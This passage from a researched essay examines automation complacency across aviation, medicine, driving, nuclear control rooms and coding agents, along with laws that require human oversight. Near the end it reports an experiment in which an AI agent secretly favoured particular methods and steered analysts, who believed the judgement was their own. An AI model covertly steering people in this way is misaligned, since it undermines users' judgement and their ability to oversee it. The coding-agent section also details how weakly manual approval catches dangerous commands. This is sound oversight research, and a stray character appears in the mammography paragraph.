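People in the 1993 experiment noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but an airline can't reasonably vary the reliability of equipment that keeps an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge also warned against adding artificial failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added work.

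Temporarily giving the task back to people has more direct support. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a similar simulation over three 30-minute sessions, again with an automated routine monitoring the engines. After 40 minutes, participants were missing most of the routine's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the routine resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than those who had not. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, but that was well under an hour, so it is unclear how often a working pilot would have to take over.

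Training can also expose people to automation failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who had met a few wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could be wrong, though they still didn't check everything they should have. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions alone don't work, and it avoids Bainbridge's objection because the false diagnoses appear only in training. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training, so well-trained operators may do somewhat better than the participants did.

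Pilots need to practice the particular skill that is fading. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. This exercises manual control, but the pilot still follows steering commands and doesn't have to work out the flight path. Casner and colleagues recommend practice without the flight director. They also recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, for which a desktop simulator may be enough.

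Existing fault-finding practice may be too narrow, though. Pilots whose airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three faults than pilots whose training didn't. One possible reason is that airlines rehearse the same few failures. A pilot who has practised one failure ten times may have learned little about diagnosing an unfamiliar one. Bainbridge similarly wrote that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training has to teach general strategies.

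Regulators have responded to some of these problems. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Since 2019 US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, the two situations that the Air France crew faced. For the reasons above, it would be hard to show from accident figures that these measures have worked. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots also fly short routes, where they make more take-offs and landings. The idea is promising because pilots who already fly short routes did better, but the study didn't test it. To measure the effect, an airline would have to have some long-haul pilots fly short routes too and compare them with others.

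Designers can also make takeovers easier. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operator then has to take over late, when the fault is at its worst. Suppose an aircraft slowly becomes unbalanced and the autopilot corrects with more and more force. If the autopilot disconnects at its limit, the pilot has to control a badly unbalanced aircraft without warning. A display of how much force the autopilot is applying could alert the pilot several minutes earlier. This remedy doesn't require the pilot to pay constant attention, but it does require the skill to respond.

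### Flying with one pilot

Some manufacturers and airlines want to reduce the number of pilots in the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, and one would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. Under either arrangement, one person would supervise the automation without a colleague to notice what they miss.

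Since 2021, EASA, the European regulator, has studied airline flights with one pilot at the controls, either during the cruise or for the whole flight. Its project concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", even if one pilot flies alone only during the cruise. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the final risk assessment. The problems include fatigue, drowsiness, pilot incapacitation and the loss of cross-checking, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

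Accidents are too rare to compare the safety of one-pilot and two-pilot flying directly, so EASA had to rely on simulations and expert judgement. It did not conclude that one pilot is definitely less safe, but it put the burden of proof on those who want the change.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants further research and new cockpit technology before it proceeds. The agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the experiments provide some support for its point about workload. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed the automation's failures when they had other tasks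 to do, and a lone pilot would have to do both pilots' tasks.

On Air France 447, two pilots were at the controls and neither diagnosed the stall, so having a second pilot does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. But the captain, who had been resting, took a minute and a half to return and then had less than three minutes to understand a situation he hadn't seen develop. A resting pilot called back during a single-pilot cruise would face the same problem, with only one colleague to explain what had happened.

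## Does the same happen in medicine, driving, nuclear control rooms and software work?

Airline pilots may have lost some of the skills that automation replaced, yet flying became much safer. When comparing other fields, it helps to ask separately whether people monitor less closely, whether they become worse at doing the task themselves, and whether the person and the system together get worse results than before.

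| Field | Less monitoring? | Less skill? | Worse combined result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Possibly | Studies disagree | No sign of it in most trials |
| Breast screening | Readers often follow wrong suggestions | Little evidence | No, in the largest trial |
| Partly automated driving | Yes | Little evidence | No clear change in crashes |
| Nuclear control rooms | Not found in simulators | Little evidence | Not found in simulators |
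| Coding agents | Yes, for single commands | Early signs among learners | Unknown |

A patient cares most about the combined result. Monitoring and skill matter more when the system makes a mistake or stops working.

### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors judge the quality of the search by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp.

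Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that AI exposure still predicted lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

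Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Rogelberg (2025). But the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so the season, a longer-term trend or a change in patients could also explain the drop. The centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, which at least made it hard for doctors to save difficult patients for the software. However, the study covered 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been busier and searched less carefully.

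The examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. One would expect this result if doctors had become worse and the software made up for half of the loss, or if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of the software. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a substitute for the adenoma detection rate that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

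| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was detectably worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% isn't good evidence that they learned, because the three with the lowest initial rates did 44% of the group's examinations before they had the software but only 12% after they stopped using it, which raised the later average. Accounting for which doctor did each examination removed almost all of the gain.

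Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas their own study measured it after the software was gone. A doctor who is used to the software's marks might search less thoroughly on a day without them, then return to old habits once they are permanently gone. That would be a lapse in monitoring rather than a lasting loss of skill. An eye-tracking study they cite fits this explanation, because doctors' eyes travelled less when the software was on.

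The results are also consistent with a modest decline in both countries. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio has an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. For experienced doctors in Norway, the interval is 0.76 to 1.12, without adjustment for differences between patients. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within both intervals and would lower a 28% detection rate to about 24%. Norway's experienced doctors may also never have relied much on the software, since it didn't help them.

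Training with AI might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with the software later did better on quality measures than doctors trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* concludes that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection when doctors use AI. Nobody yet knows whether this prevents cancer deaths, and many of the extra finds are tiny. With AI, doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

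### Breast screening

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI advice affects radiologists. In the学study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
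|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The comparison doesn't show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings of brain scans with and without AI. Among scans on which the software had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

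AI can also make people read faster. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds. They missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, and the radiologists had no earlier images for comparison, so they may read differently at work.

MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme, measured results for patients. It assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software highlighted suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

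In one trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false positives and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. HealthDay (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93.

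The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, because the interval implied by these counts runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial instead aimed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. It didn't test whether the radiologists could still read equally well without the software.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments with wrong suggestions, because the combined result of radiologist and AI depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would be right 75% of the time alone, and is as accurate after right and wrong AI suggestions as those in Dratsch's experiment. If the AI is right 70% of the time, as in the main part of that experiment, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 71%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 80%, even though the radiologist still follows many of its mistakes.

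MASAI also used AI to assign a second human reader only to the highest-risk mammograms, much as the payments company in the earlier example does better by checking only its riskiest tenth. But every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial is weak evidence for removing people altogether.

### Partly automated driving

Many new cars can steer and keep their distance on a motorway, but the driver must still watch the road. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) observed 20 drivers in Massachusetts for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Ten had a Volvo that could also keep itself in the centre of its lane. With this system on, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, after a month as at the start.

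Cars use warnings to try to keep drivers attentive. IIHS, the insurer-funded safety institute, observed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they increasingly did other things between warnings. A driver may be able to silence a warning by putting a hand on the wheel without watching the road. Cameras that track the driver's eyes probably measure attention better, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

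It is less clear whether this inattention has made partly automated cars more dangerous overall. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute examined crash and insurance records for several Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking has shown a clear benefit. Partial automation may do very little, or its benefits may roughly cancel the harm from inattention.

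In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, the US road safety regulator identified 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. An attentive driver can usually brake or steer in that time. But as with aviation accidents, the crashes don't show how often drivers noticed a hazard and took over successfully.

The best-documented failure occurred on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and repeatedly lost track of where she was heading.

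The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, looked up about a second before impact but did not brake until after the collision.

The car had been travelling at about 44 miles per hour. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, and the car covered that distance in the last 2.9 seconds before impact. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

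The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the operator as almost the only safeguard.

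### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that laboratory results carry over to complex workplaces, tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. They did not find the usual trade-off, in which more automation helps operators while it works but makes it harder for them to take over when it fails.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it may have had too few participants to detect the effect, or levels of automation too similar to produce it. Small samples are a serious concern in this field because operators and simulators are scarce. Suppose a study tests ten crews, each with both more and less automation. If more automation lowers performance by half a standard deviation, the study would miss the effect about seven times out of ten.

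But nuclear operators may also be better protected. They work in crews, so a colleague can notice what one person misses. US operators must pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator, where they practise handling faults they may never see at the plant. Many processes in a plant also change slowly enough for the crew to discuss them before acting.

If the study was just too small, the trade-off should appear in a larger one. If training and teamwork protect operators, the trade-off should appear when people work alone or without recent practice, even in the same simulator. Until someone runs such tests, the nuclear results are a reason to doubt that the trade-off is universal, but they don't show that automation in control rooms is harmless.

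### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent writes and changes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it when they wanted.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong (supervision by exception).

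The figures are also consistent with neglect. Users who have switched approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad action, which they could otherwise have refused, so interruptions should rise even if attention doesn't. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If their turns are twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones.

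Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's own model classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the underlying sessions.

Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably not have used it that much.

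An example shows what these records leave out. Suppose two developers each supervise 1,000 turns without approving individual actions, and in 20 of those turns the agent is about to do damage.

| Developer | Turns interrupted | Harmful turns stopped | Harmful turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches for trouble | 90 | 16 | 4 |
| Interrupts for unrelated reasons | 90 | 2 | 18 |

Both developers interrupt 9% of turns, so they look identical in Anthropic's data. The second developer stops harmful turns about as often as harmless ones, as someone interrupting at random would. To tell neglect from supervision by exception, researchers need to know which actions were harmful, whether the user stopped them, and whether the user did so before the damage was irreversible. They would also need to follow the same users over time.

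Similarly, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. If only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, so they weren't agreeing to everything. They may save their attention for plans because one bad plan can waste an hour of work.

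An experiment that Anthropic described in August provides more direct evidence. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In real use, people refuse about 3% of all requests, so the danger seems to have made little difference late in a session.

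Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automated reviewer to replace manual approval. The testers also had no project or data of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, with a detection rate of 13.6%, the approval step probably offers much less protection than it appears to.

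Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check the commands a coding agent asks to run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. People who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, so awareness of the risk didn't seem to be enough. Perhaps this is because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

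Developers don't seem to want more approval requests. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much a coding agent can do alone, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also supervise agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work and testing the results, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

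Agents also produce too much output for people to read. Inc. Russia describes Anthropic's report on its own staff, in which agents were working six hours for every hour of human work by August 2026. Even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. People therefore have to supervise partly by exception, which works only if they are told about the right exceptions.

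Since August 2026, Claude Code has increasingly used a second AI model to review actions by default, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this as the starting mode in recent versions. Later figures on how often people approve actions will partly reflect the new default, so they will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

The evidence on programmers' skills is thinner. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 developers worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without one. This shows that people may learn less when AI does the work, but not that experienced programmers forget what they know.

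It is still unclear whether developers and agents together produce worse software. The reversal rate stayed flat at the company that doubled its code output, but that rate covers only the faults someone noticed.

### Laws that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

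An amending law postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

Decisions about public benefits can count as high-risk under the Act, but its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act therefore probably would not have covered MiDAS, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan.

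EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects if they are "based solely on automated processing", whatever the technology. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having a person approve each decision. The EU's highest court made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

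Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and objected that people often can't do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green also objected that requiring an overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable while shifting the blame for its errors from the agency or developer to the overseer. Blame fell similarly in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

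Some experiments support the first objection. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. Discrimination is particularly hard to spot one case at a time, because each decision may look reasonable on its own.

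People may also not notice how much a system influences them. In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, 50 analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farm programme. The agent secretly favoured one of two reasonable methods at each of four steps. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without influence, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. When they had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other method, they switched 60% of the time. Yet 52% thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

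Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker, and in the main analysis it could have been due to chance, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out. But the experiment still raises a problem for Article 14, because people who think a judgement is their own have little reason to guard against automation bias.

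Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the system. This standard is sensible but may be too narrow if applied only to error detection. An official who rarely catches mistakes may still listen to someone's explanation or correct a decision after a complaint. An agency could test these tasks separately from monitoring. It could insert known errors to see how many the official catches, then submit valid complaints to see how many lead to a correction.
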